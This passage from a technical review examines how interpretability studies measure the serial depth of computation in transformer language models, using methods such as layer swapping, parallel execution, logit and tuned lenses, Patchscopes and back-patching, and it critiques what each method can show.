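Harm alone doesn't prove such a need, however. Suppose one layer adds $f(x)$ to the residual stream $x$, and the next layer adds $g$ of whatever it receives. The two layers can run in four ways:

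| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal | $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$ |
| First layer skipped | $x + g(x)$ |
| Layers swapped | $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$ |
| Layers in parallel | $x + f(x) + g(x)$ |

Skipping the first of two layers removes its output from both the final sum and the second layer's input, and either change could cause a drop in performance. Swapping the layers keeps both but gives each an input it never received in training. Running them in parallel tests dependence most cleanly, because the only change is that the second layer no longer receives the first one's output.

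A model that still works after these changes may use a long chain. For example, a 32-layer model could run 16 dependent steps through layers 1, 3, 5 and so on. Swapping any two neighbouring layers would leave the odd-numbered layers in their original order, so the chain would stay intact.

### Swapped and parallel layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. On a million tokens, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia models. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some operations can run in either order. They suspect that residual connections make a transformer behave like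 an ensemble of shallower networks, as Veit and colleagues argued for image classifiers. But most tokens in ordinary text probably don't need a long chain of steps, so average accuracy could stay high even if the model became much worse at predicting the few that do.

Larger changes show that order does matter. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, left the first and last layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B in place and altered a growing number of layers in the middle. They skipped these layers, reversed them, shuffled them, or ran them in parallel and averaged the results. Average performance on five benchmarks declined gradually in every case. Random order, which keeps some pairs of layers in their original sequence, did less damage than complete reversal, which keeps none. Both versions used the same layers, so the difference must come from the order.

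Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged result back through the parallel layers several times. This helped considerably, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. That would be expected if the layers depend on each other's outputs, because each repetition gives every layer the others' latest outputs. But the repetitions may help simply by restoring the size of the update. The average of ten updates is a tenth of their sum, so ten repetitions bring the total update back to roughly its normal size.

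In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) used parallel execution to measure depth. They define effective depth as the shortest depth at which a model can use its existing representations without a significant loss of performance. In Llama 2 7B, they grouped layers 4 to 29 into 13 pairs and ran the two layers of each pair in parallel, reducing the sequential steps from 32 to 19.

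Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.1. A perplexity of 6.2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.2 equally likely tokens. An increase of almost half is hard to call insignificant, so 19 is not a reliable estimate of the model's effective depth. For any prediction that stays the same, 19 sequential layers were enough, though the intact model may still use a longer chain.

### The greater sensitivity of mathematics

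Mathematics was the main exception to the gradual decline that Sun and colleagues found. Running layers in parallel caused a steep drop on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, but not on the other four benchmarks. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations for the cost of three sets of clothes but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 50.50 for 3 × 16.50 and 142 for 3 × 42. Sun and colleagues suggest that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single forward pass.

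Answer length could also explain part of the drop. On GSM8K the model has to write out a solution, whereas on a test like HellaSwag it only has to give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong ones. If each token of a 100-token solution has a 99% chance of being right, the whole solution has only a 37% chance.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) rule out this explanation for some of the damage. They removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance on GSM8K and on a coding test but left summaries about as good as before. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the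 middle, so this damage occurs within a single forward pass.

This is good evidence that arithmetic depends on those layers, but it isn't evidence that the layers use each other's outputs, because removing a layer also removes what it adds to the residual stream. Running the same layers in parallel on the same 200 questions would be a better test of whether they have to run in order.

Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from models and found that fine-tuning only partly restored their performance. After training on GSM8K solutions, a pruned Llama improved from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the intact model had scored 79.3%. The remaining layers apparently couldn't take over all the work of the removed ones, at least with this amount of training. We can't attribute the whole shortfall to depth, since pruning also removes parameters and the knowledge stored in them.

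### How much one layer affects later ones

Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer influences every later one, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their results come from 10 random GSM8K examples. They repeated the main measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models.

They began with the size of each layer's update. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the layer's update is $u_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, and its relative size is

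$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

The relative size of updates would decline gradually even if every layer did equally important work, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every update has length 1 and is orthogonal to the earlier ones, the stream has length 2 after four updates and length 8 after 64, so the relative size of the next update falls from 50% to 12.5%. The sharp drop in the middle needs another explanation, which could as easily be a change in how the model writes its results as a change in how many steps it performs.

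Csordás and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between each update and the stream it is added to. The similarity is positive if the update strengthens what is already there, negative if it partly erases it, and zero if it points in an unrelated direction. It was mostly positive in the early layers, largely negative for the rest of the first half, then switched to positive around the middle. They interpret this switch as a change from building features to refining them. However, the measure can miss a new result, because a layer can add one while also strengthening or erasing something else.

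Neither measure tests whether one layer depends on another. For that, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers:

1. Run a prompt normally and save every layer's update.
2. Run it again, but skip layer $s$ and let all later layers respond to the change.
3. For each later layer $\ell$, compare its new update $\bar{u}_\ell$ with the original.

The effect of layer $s$ on layer $\ell$ is

$$E(s,\ell) = \max \frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

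where the maximum is over all token positions and prompts. Suppose a later layer normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 0) after the skip. The difference has length 4, so the effect is 0.8. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum instead of the average because a model might use some layers only on the rare occasions when it needs a deep computation.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the updates of later layers, but it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore seem to do important work largely independently of each other. Consistent with this, the logit lens showed the predicted tokens starting to approach the final prediction around the network's midpoint.

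A second version of the test measured effects on future tokens only. Csordás and colleagues chose a position in the text, skipped a layer there and at every earlier position, and recorded the changes at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the top. Later tokens apparently depend little on what most of these layers compute.

A small $E$ doesn't prove independence. If a late layer performs one crucial step and a lot of routine adjustment, losing that step may change only a small part of its update. Later updates are also small relative to the stream, so skipping one changes the next layer's input less. Finally, ten prompts may not include the rare deep computations that the maximum is meant to catch, and adding more prompts could only raise the maximum.

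Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, behaved differently. Its early layers seemed to work independently and gather information, and it began to combine information from different tokens only at around layer 40. A single layer did most of this combining. We therefore can't assume that the important dependencies are always in the first half of a network.

The skipping test also doesn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. For example, layer 5 may affect layer 20 only by changing layer 12's output. To measure only direct effects, Csordás and colleagues subtracted the earlier layer's update from the later layer's original input and recomputed only the later layer. They found isolated pairs of layers, some far apart, in which the earlier layer strongly affected the later one. These could be parts of multi-layer mechanisms such as induction circuits.

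### Longer problems and later layers

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the later steps of a problem use later layers by applying residual erasure, which replaces the vector at one position and layer with an average vector that has no information specific to the prompt. If the answer changes, it still depended on information from that position.

In an arithmetic problem with several steps, the numbers for the last step should matter longest. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same layer, near the middle of the network. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question, but the second half of the network again had little effect.

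This result is compatible with a long chain, because attention can copy a number to the last token position well before the model uses it. Erasing the original position after that has no effect, even if the model doesn't use the copy for another ten layers. Residual erasure shows the last layer at which the model reads from a position, which can be much earlier than the last layer at which it uses the information.

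The method can detect deeper processing in some models, though. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, applied the same test to four examples, and found that later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers, and strongest when the training didn't also require the model to predict the question. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. These comparisons make the lack of an effect in the large pretrained models more informative, but they rest on a few examples inspected by eye.

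For a more systematic test, Csordás and colleagues summarised each layer's importance in a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on future tokens, averaged over later layers. The score is the average layer number, weighted by $e_\ell$, so it rises if the model relies more on late layers. The score didn't rise with difficulty on competition problems from the MATH dataset, or with the number of hops on questions from MQuAKE. Each difficulty level and each number of hops had 20 random examples.

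The depth score measures where the influential layers are, not how many steps they perform in sequence. The score is 5.5 if layers 1 to 10 are equally important and form a chain of ten steps, but it is also 5.5 if only layers 5 and 6 matter and neither uses the other's output. The score also counts only effects on later positions, so it can largely miss a chain that runs at the answer's position and ends in the answer.

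A flat score on MQuAKE may also have nothing to do with efficient use of layers. In Greenblatt's tests, even much newer models scored near chance on four-hop questions without written reasoning. If the Llama models can't answer such questions either, there may be no extra steps to detect. A better comparison would use only questions that the model answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps.

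Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models don't break problems into subproblems and combine the solutions. This goes further than their evidence, which is only that these tests found no increase in depth on longer problems. A model could follow a two-hop chain for every two-hop question and still use about the same range of layers for all questions. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the models solve the problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), however, found limited evidence that pretrained models use more layers for longer chains.

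### Comparing a shallow model with a deeper one

To find out what extra layers do, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) to predict the large model's residual stream from the small one's. They then measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true vector.

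Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. If the deeper model performed entirely new computations in its last 20 layers, those layers should be hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

The experiment covers only one pair of models, and the error mostly depends on whatever makes up most of the vector. An extra intermediate result could be a tiny part of the residual stream, so failing to predict it would barely change the error. The maps are therefore decent evidence that the two models process text in a similar overall order, but weak evidence that their longest chains have the same length.

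Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tend to perform better across 132 open models, even after accounting for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require longer chains of dependent steps. If many layers make similar estimates with different errors, adding the estimates averages out some of the errors. The paper attributes most of the benefit of depth in language models to this averaging. It also finds that predicting factual statements involves two groups of layers with different functions, so there could be averaging within each group and a dependent step between them.

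Training also affects how much a model relies on its late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that start with few layers and gain more during training. These models had higher depth scores than an ordinary model, particularly on mathematics, and skipping their late layers hurt performance more. In one comparison, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

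### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these measurements into numbers that can be compared across models. They define effective depth in three ways, each based on a cut-off:

- the layer where the average cosine similarity between updates and the stream changes from negative to positive
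- the layer where the difference between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum (they measure this difference by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions)
- the first layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens under the logit lens and the final five exceeds 0.3

They applied the scores to Qwen 2.5 models and to versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. The table gives the number of layers up to each cut-off on GSM8K:

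| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| 1.5B reasoning | 28 | 17 | 2 | 24 |
| 7B Instruct | 28 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 7B reasoning | 28 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| 14B Instruct | 48 | 33 | 42 | 46 |
| 14B reasoning | 48 | 31 | 40 | 45 |
| 32B Instruct | 64 | 47 | 59 | 61 |
| 32B reasoning | 64 | 43 | 56 | 59 |

The effective depth grows with the number of layers but stays at a similar fraction of the total. Training on long reasoning doesn't increase it, which suggests the reasoning models perform better because they generate more tokens rather than because they do more computation per token. Harder questions don't consistently increase it either. For the 32B Instruct model, the cosine cut-off came after 44 layers on HellaSwag, 47 on GSM8K and 44 on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

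These scores can't show whether longer chains occur, because none of them tests whether one layer depends on another. Two models could reach the same cut-off at layer 40, one after a long chain and the other after a lot of parallel work. The definitions also give depths that differ by 16 layers for the 32B reasoning model on GSM8K. One result in the table is clearly unreliable, since by KL divergence the 1.5B reasoning model has an effective depth of 2 on GSM8K but 21 on HellaSwag and 25 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are somewhat unstable, particularly those based on the logit lens.

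### Prompt processing and generation

A layer may matter while the model processes a prompt but not while it generates the answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested this, mainly on Qwen3-8B-Base, in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026). They skipped a layer either throughout the run or only during prompt processing, then measured how much the updates of later layers changed. They also subtracted a layer's update from the input of a later layer, as Csordás and colleagues had done.

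Skipping middle layers caused the largest changes in each version, even when the skipped layer worked normally again during generation. The model must therefore have stored something while processing the prompt that it used later, since every new token can still access the prompt's keys and values. A smaller set of analyses on four other models showed the same qualitative pattern.

For layer skipping, Zhang and colleagues averaged each layer's update over the generated sequence, whereas Csordás and colleagues took the maximum effect. An average is less sensitive to a single unusual token, but it can dilute the effect of a step that the model performs at only one or two positions. Zhang and colleagues' results are better suited to finding the layers that matter generally than the longest chain of dependent steps behind one answer.

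Looped transformers allow a more direct comparison, because the number of passes can differ between prompt processing and generation. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) reports an experiment with Huginn on GSM8K. Reducing the passes from 14 to 8 in both phases lowered accuracy by 11.0 percentage points. With 8 passes for the prompt and 14 for generation, accuracy was 0.7 points higher than with 14 for both.

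The last position of the prompt had to keep the full number of passes because it produces the first token of the answer. This fits the idea that much of the serial work happens where the model produces its output. But the difference between phases was much smaller in a looped version of OLMo, and on some tasks the prompt also needed more passes. The models write out their solutions to GSM8K problems, so the experiment doesn't show how many passes they would need to answer immediately.

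### Similarity across all layers

The remaining score is also called "effective depth" but measures something quite different. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measure how much the residual stream changes from layer to layer. They feed 10,000 passages into a model and, at each layer, average the vectors over all tokens in a passage to get one vector per passage. They compare layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two layers arrange the passages in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

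Let $\varrho(k)$ be the average CKA between layers that are $k$ layers apart. For a model with $L$ layers, effective depth is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\,\varrho(k)}$$

There are $L - k$ pairs of layers at distance $k$, so the denominator adds up the similarities of all pairs, counting each pair in both directions and each layer once with itself. Effective depth, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is one divided by the average of these $L^2$ similarities, so it equals $L$ if all layers are unrelated and 1 if all are identical.

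A network whose layers all do distinct work may not score close to $L$, because every state in the residual stream contains the updates of all earlier layers, so even completely distinct updates produce similar states. Suppose the starting vector is zero and each layer adds an update of the same size that is uncorrelated with the others. The state after layer $l$ is the sum of $l$ updates, and the state after a later layer $m$ is that sum plus $m - l$ more updates.

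The two states share $l$ updates. CKA squares the shared amount and divides it by the product of the two totals, so their similarity is

$$\frac{l^2}{l \times m} = \frac{l}{m}$$

A four-layer network then has these similarities:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Layer 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Layer 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Layer 4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

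The 16 entries add up to 10, so the average is 0.625 and the effective depth is 1.6. For $L$ layers, the similarities of layer $m$ with the layers before it add up to

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \ldots + (m-1)}{m} = \frac{m-1}{2}$$

Adding this up over all layers gives $L(L-1)/4$. Counting every pair in both directions doubles this, and the $L$ similarities of layers with themselves bring the total to $L(L+1)/2$. Dividing the number of entries, $L^2$, by this total gives

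$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This reference value is always below 2. A 32-layer network in which every layer makes a completely distinct update scores 1.94, and a thousand-layer network of the same kind would score 1.998.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, and fifteen scored below the reference, by 21% to 44%. The table shows seven of them:

| Model | Layers | Reference | Measured | Difference |
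|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1.71 | 1.23 | 28% below |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 44% below |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% below |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 18% above |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% below |

Gemma's high score seems to depend on unusually long vectors at some positions, since the score fell below the reference when Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. For the other models, they attribute the shortfall largely to correlated updates. The shortfall disappeared when they allowed for the measured correlations, but not when they allowed for differences in update size.

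They warn that a low score doesn't show that a model leaves layers unused. The same architectures with random weights had similar scores. For OLMo-2-13B, $D_{\text{eff}}$ was about 0.029 times the number of layers both before and after training. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio of $D_{\text{eff}}$ to layers performed better on two benchmarks, although they were also larger and mostly deeper. The six-layer Pythia model scored higher than the 32-layer OLMo-2-7B, which would make no sense if the score counted useful steps.

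The score can't measure serial depth, because the derivation of the reference requires the updates to be uncorrelated but doesn't depend on how the network computes them. The score is 1.94 whether each layer needs the previous layer's result or all 32 work in parallel from the same input. CKA also ignores rotations, so it can't detect a layer that reorganises all the information in the stream without changing how the passages relate to each other.

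### Which scores measure dependence

To test whether a later layer depends on an earlier one, an experiment must change the earlier layer's output and recompute the later layer. The other scores measure where the influential layers are, how large the layers' updates are, or how similar the layers' states are.

| Measurement | What it measures | Bound on used depth |
|---|---|---|
| Running layers in parallel | whether the result survives without dependence between those layers | none for the intact model, but shows a depth that is enough if the answer stays the same |
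| Swapping neighbouring layers | sensitivity to the order of two layers | none |
| Effect of a skipped layer on later updates | direct and indirect dependence | none without a verified chain to the answer |
| Subtracting one layer's update from another's input | direct dependence | none without a verified chain to the answer |
| Residual erasure | how long the model needs a position's vector | none |
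| Depth score | location of the influential layers | none |
| Update size and cosine similarity | size and direction of updates | none |
| Hu and colleagues' cut-offs | direction of updates, or similarity to the final prediction | none |
| Linear maps between models | similarity between two models' states | none |
| $D_{\text{eff}}$ | similarity between one model's states | none |

Direct dependence comes closest to what a lower bound requires, but separate links may not form a chain. Suppose subtracting layer 5's update changes layer 12, and subtracting layer 12's update changes layer 20. Layer 12 may use layer 5's output to identify a country, while layer 20 uses something unrelated from layer 12, such as the language of the text. The two links then don't form a chain of three dependent steps.

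## The layer at which an intermediate value becomes readable

Researchers can also look for a chain by finding out when its intermediate values appear. If a model works out a country from a city and then a currency from the country, the country should become readable at a lower layer than the currency. The timing method has four steps:

1. Choose questions with known intermediate values, and keep those the model answers correctly.
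2. Read the residual stream after every layer, at one or more token positions, with a method that turns an internal state into words.
3. For each value, record the first layer at which it passes a threshold, such as being the top-ranked token.
4. Compare the order of these layers with the order of the steps.

The order in which intermediate values become readable is better evidence against a chain of steps than for one. Suppose the currency is readable after layer 10, but the country is not readable anywhere until layer 15. The currency at layer 10 then can't have been computed from the country, unless the reading method missed an earlier copy of the country. If the country becomes readable first, later layers may still not use it.

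### Turning an internal state into words

The logit lens applies the output layer directly to the state after layer $\ell$, without the updates that later layers would add:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The method needs no training, but it works only if layer $\ell$ stores information in roughly the format that the output matrix can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it often does not. On one passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B, a 32-layer model, before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. With such models, the logit lens would record a late layer for almost any value. It may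 also miss a value entirely, because information the model uses may never become a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first translates the state into the final layer's format, using a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ learned separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens's translation was trained to match the model's final prediction, and it came much closer than the logit lens did. But this training target is a problem for timing. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the training favors showing "8" as soon as the state correlates with that answer, but doesn't favor showing "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step,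 the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. A timing study that used the tuned lens could therefore detect the answer early without ever detecting the bridge entity.

The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces $A_\ell$ with the effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. In Claude Opus 4.5, on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the values 21, 42 and 49 were all absent for roughly the first third of the model and then rose in the lens's rankings together. The value 21 reached the top first, at about 71% of the model's depth. The value 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Because the three values rose together at first, a looser threshold might have recorded almost the same layer for all of them.

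Another limitation of these lenses is that they look for single tokens. In the vocabulary of the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" is one token after a space but two without it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, also found that uninformative tokens common to many images pushed the name of the pictured object down the rankings, so they subtracted an average state before reading. Details like these can change the layer at which a value passes the threshold, even in the same model.

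A trained probe can find a value in any format its classifier can separate, but it needs labelled examples and can only choose from a fixed list of answers. It can also give too early a layer for a value, because the probe may learn to map a representation of Paris to the label France before the model has computed France.

Patchscopes uses a language model as the reader. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the method, which for entities works like this:

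1. Run the question and save the state at one layer and position.
2. Start a second run on a prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the state of "x" with the saved state.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether its text names the entity.

Reading the same token at successive layers can show how the representation of a name develops. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, the first three layers gave descriptions of Wales as a country, layers 4 and 5 gave descriptions of a royal title, and only layer 6 gave a description of Diana herself.

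However, the rest of the reading model runs after the replacement and may add information that wasn't in the saved state, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the reading model could write about John Lennon when the state represents only the song "Imagine". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Ministral models and found that Patchscopes did no better than a baseline with no access to the inspected model's state. Patchscopes may therefore record a value before the inspected model has computed it, whereas the logit lens often records it well afterwards.

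### Two hops in lower and upper layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied Patchscopes to prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 questions from the fact database Wikidata and filtered them separately for each model. One filter removed a question like this one if the model still answered correctly without the song's title, because it may have guessed a famous person. The other removed it if the model answered correctly without the words "the performer of", because the answer may be closely associated with the song itself.

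They read two positions, the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") and the last token of the whole prompt ("is"). The table gives the average first layer at which Patchscopes found each entity, for questions the model answered correctly. The percentages are the shares of questions in which it found the entity at any layer.

| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
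|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In all six models, the bridge became readable at the first hop between 3.6 and 9.2 layers before the answer became readable at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers resolve the first hop, the middle layers carry the result to the last token, and the upper layers resolve the second hop.

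At the last token itself, though, the bridge became readable later than the answer in three of the six models. This counts against the idea that the model first copies Lennon's name to the last token and then looks up his wife. But the model could still chain the steps in another way. For example, an attention head could fetch the spouse directly from what the model has already stored at "Imagine".

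The averages also leave out every question in which Patchscopes found nothing. If a bridge forms at layer 5 in half the questions and at layer 15 in the other half, but Patchscopes detects only the early ones, the reported average would be 5 instead of 10. For Llama 3 8B, the bridge average covers 46% of the questions and the answer average covers 74%, so the two are taken over different sets of questions.

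The measured layer also depends on the method used to read the hidden state. At the first hop, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge from low-layer states by patching them into the reading prompt, even though the logit lens didn't place the bridge among the top tokens. With the logit lens alone, they would have recorded a much later layer for the first hop.

An intervention experiment supports the same order in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that replaced either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths on 50 two-hop prompts. Replacing the intermediate took effect earlier than replacing the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This comparison doesn't depend on when a value first appears in a list of top tokens.

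### Feeding a later state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. They suspected that the model resolves the first hop too late for the remaining layers to supply the second fact. The timings support this only weakly. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 11.9 on average in the failures and at 8.9 in the successes, but in two of the six models it became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

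To test the idea, they introduced back-patching. They ran a question and saved the state after a later layer, then ran the same question again and put the saved state into the same position at an earlier layer. If a 32-layer model's state after layer 20 replaces its state after layer 5, the saved state goes through another 27 layers, for a total of 47.

Back-patching at the last token corrected between 36% (Llama 2 13B) and 62% (Pythia 12B) of the failures. At the last token of the first hop, the range was 32% to 66%. So the weights often contain everything needed for the answer, and the model can produce it if some layers run again.

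Biran and colleagues used a lenient criterion for these percentages, counting a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations of a later and an earlier layer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. The percentages therefore measure how often at least one combination works, not how often a particular one does. A stricter test would be to choose one combination using half of the questions and test it on the rest. Patching in states from unrelated questions would also be a useful control, to measure how many answers become correct by chance.

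A model that "runs out of layers" may have too few layers left for the second hop, or enough layers may remain but not store the second fact. Back-patching can't separate these explanations because it provides both extra layers and another pass through the lower layers. It also gives no bound on the used depth of an ordinary forward pass, because the repaired answer comes from a longer computation than the model can normally perform.

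### Answers that appear before the first bridge

If models resolve one hop after another, the final answer should appear later as the number of hops grows. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, using GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They kept questions for which the model answered the full question and every single hop correctly, and used the same Patchscopes prompt as Biran and colleagues. These are the average first layers for Llama 3 8B:

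| Value and position | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge at the subject's last token | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.61 |
| Final answer at the question's last token | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at layer 4.24, before the first bridge at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. If both measurements are right, the early answer must have come from something other than that bridge, because a layer can't use a value that forms in a later layer.

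Liu and colleagues explain it with a recall-and-extract account. In their view, MLPs in the early layers recall many related facts at once, and the context at each token influences which facts come up. By the last token, the wording of the whole question may be enough to bring up a likely answer before the model has worked out the bridges. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the relevant answer from what the model has recalled. They describe the probability of the final answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over routes:

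$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

On one route $\pi$ the model goes through every hop in order, and on another it recalls the answer directly. For example, if the model takes the hop-by-hop route with probability 0.6 and succeeds on it 70% of the time, and otherwise takes the direct route and succeeds 40% of the time, it answers correctly with probability 0.58.

On this account, back-patching works because a later state makes it easier for the early layers to recall the answer, not because the model needs more layers. The account is plausible but hard to refute with timing data, because it permits both orders. Under it, the hop-by-hop route was dominant if the bridge appears first, and direct recall was dominant if the answer appears first.

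The evidence for inversion is also weaker than the four-hop averages suggest. Only one of the six combinations of model and question length shows the final answer before the first bridge on average. In GPT-J, the four-hop answer appeared at layer 9.47 and the first bridge at layer 5.37, the order a chain predicts. In Llama 3 8B, the answer came after the first bridge on two-hop and three-hop questions.

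Noise in the early layers could explain much of that one case. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes can produce random text when it reads these layers, and that the text may happen to name a common entity, such as a country. Biran and colleagues patched the state from each layer of a 32-layer model into every layer of the reading prompt and generated three texts each time. This produced 96 texts per layer, and one match was enough. If each text independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the answer by accident, the chance of a false match would be 9% at any one layer and 62% somewhere in the first ten. Since the method records the first match, a false match in an early layer can only lower the average.

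Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by discarding the 90% of texts least similar to the question. When they applied this filter to the whole dataset, the answer appeared at layer 5.76 and the first bridge at 5.93, so the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. When they applied it to each question separately, the gap was 0.78 layers. The answer still appeared before the first bridge in both cases, but a difference of 0.17 layers is too small to support a conclusion about mechanism.

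Another result casts doubt on the early answers. On the same four-hop questions, the subject first became readable at layer 4.37, slightly later than the final answer. A model can hardly have followed four facts about a subject before recognising it, so either the reader detected the subject too late, or the early answers are mostly accidental matches or guesses based on the wording. If longer questions more often end in a country or another common answer, accidental matches and guesses would also become more frequent with more hops, as the inversion does.

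The best evidence for inversion comes from comparing the two values within single questions, which avoids averages over different sets of questions. Liu and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B, using only questions in which Patchscopes found both the first bridge and the final answer:

| Hops | Questions compared | Answer first | Same layer | Bridge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
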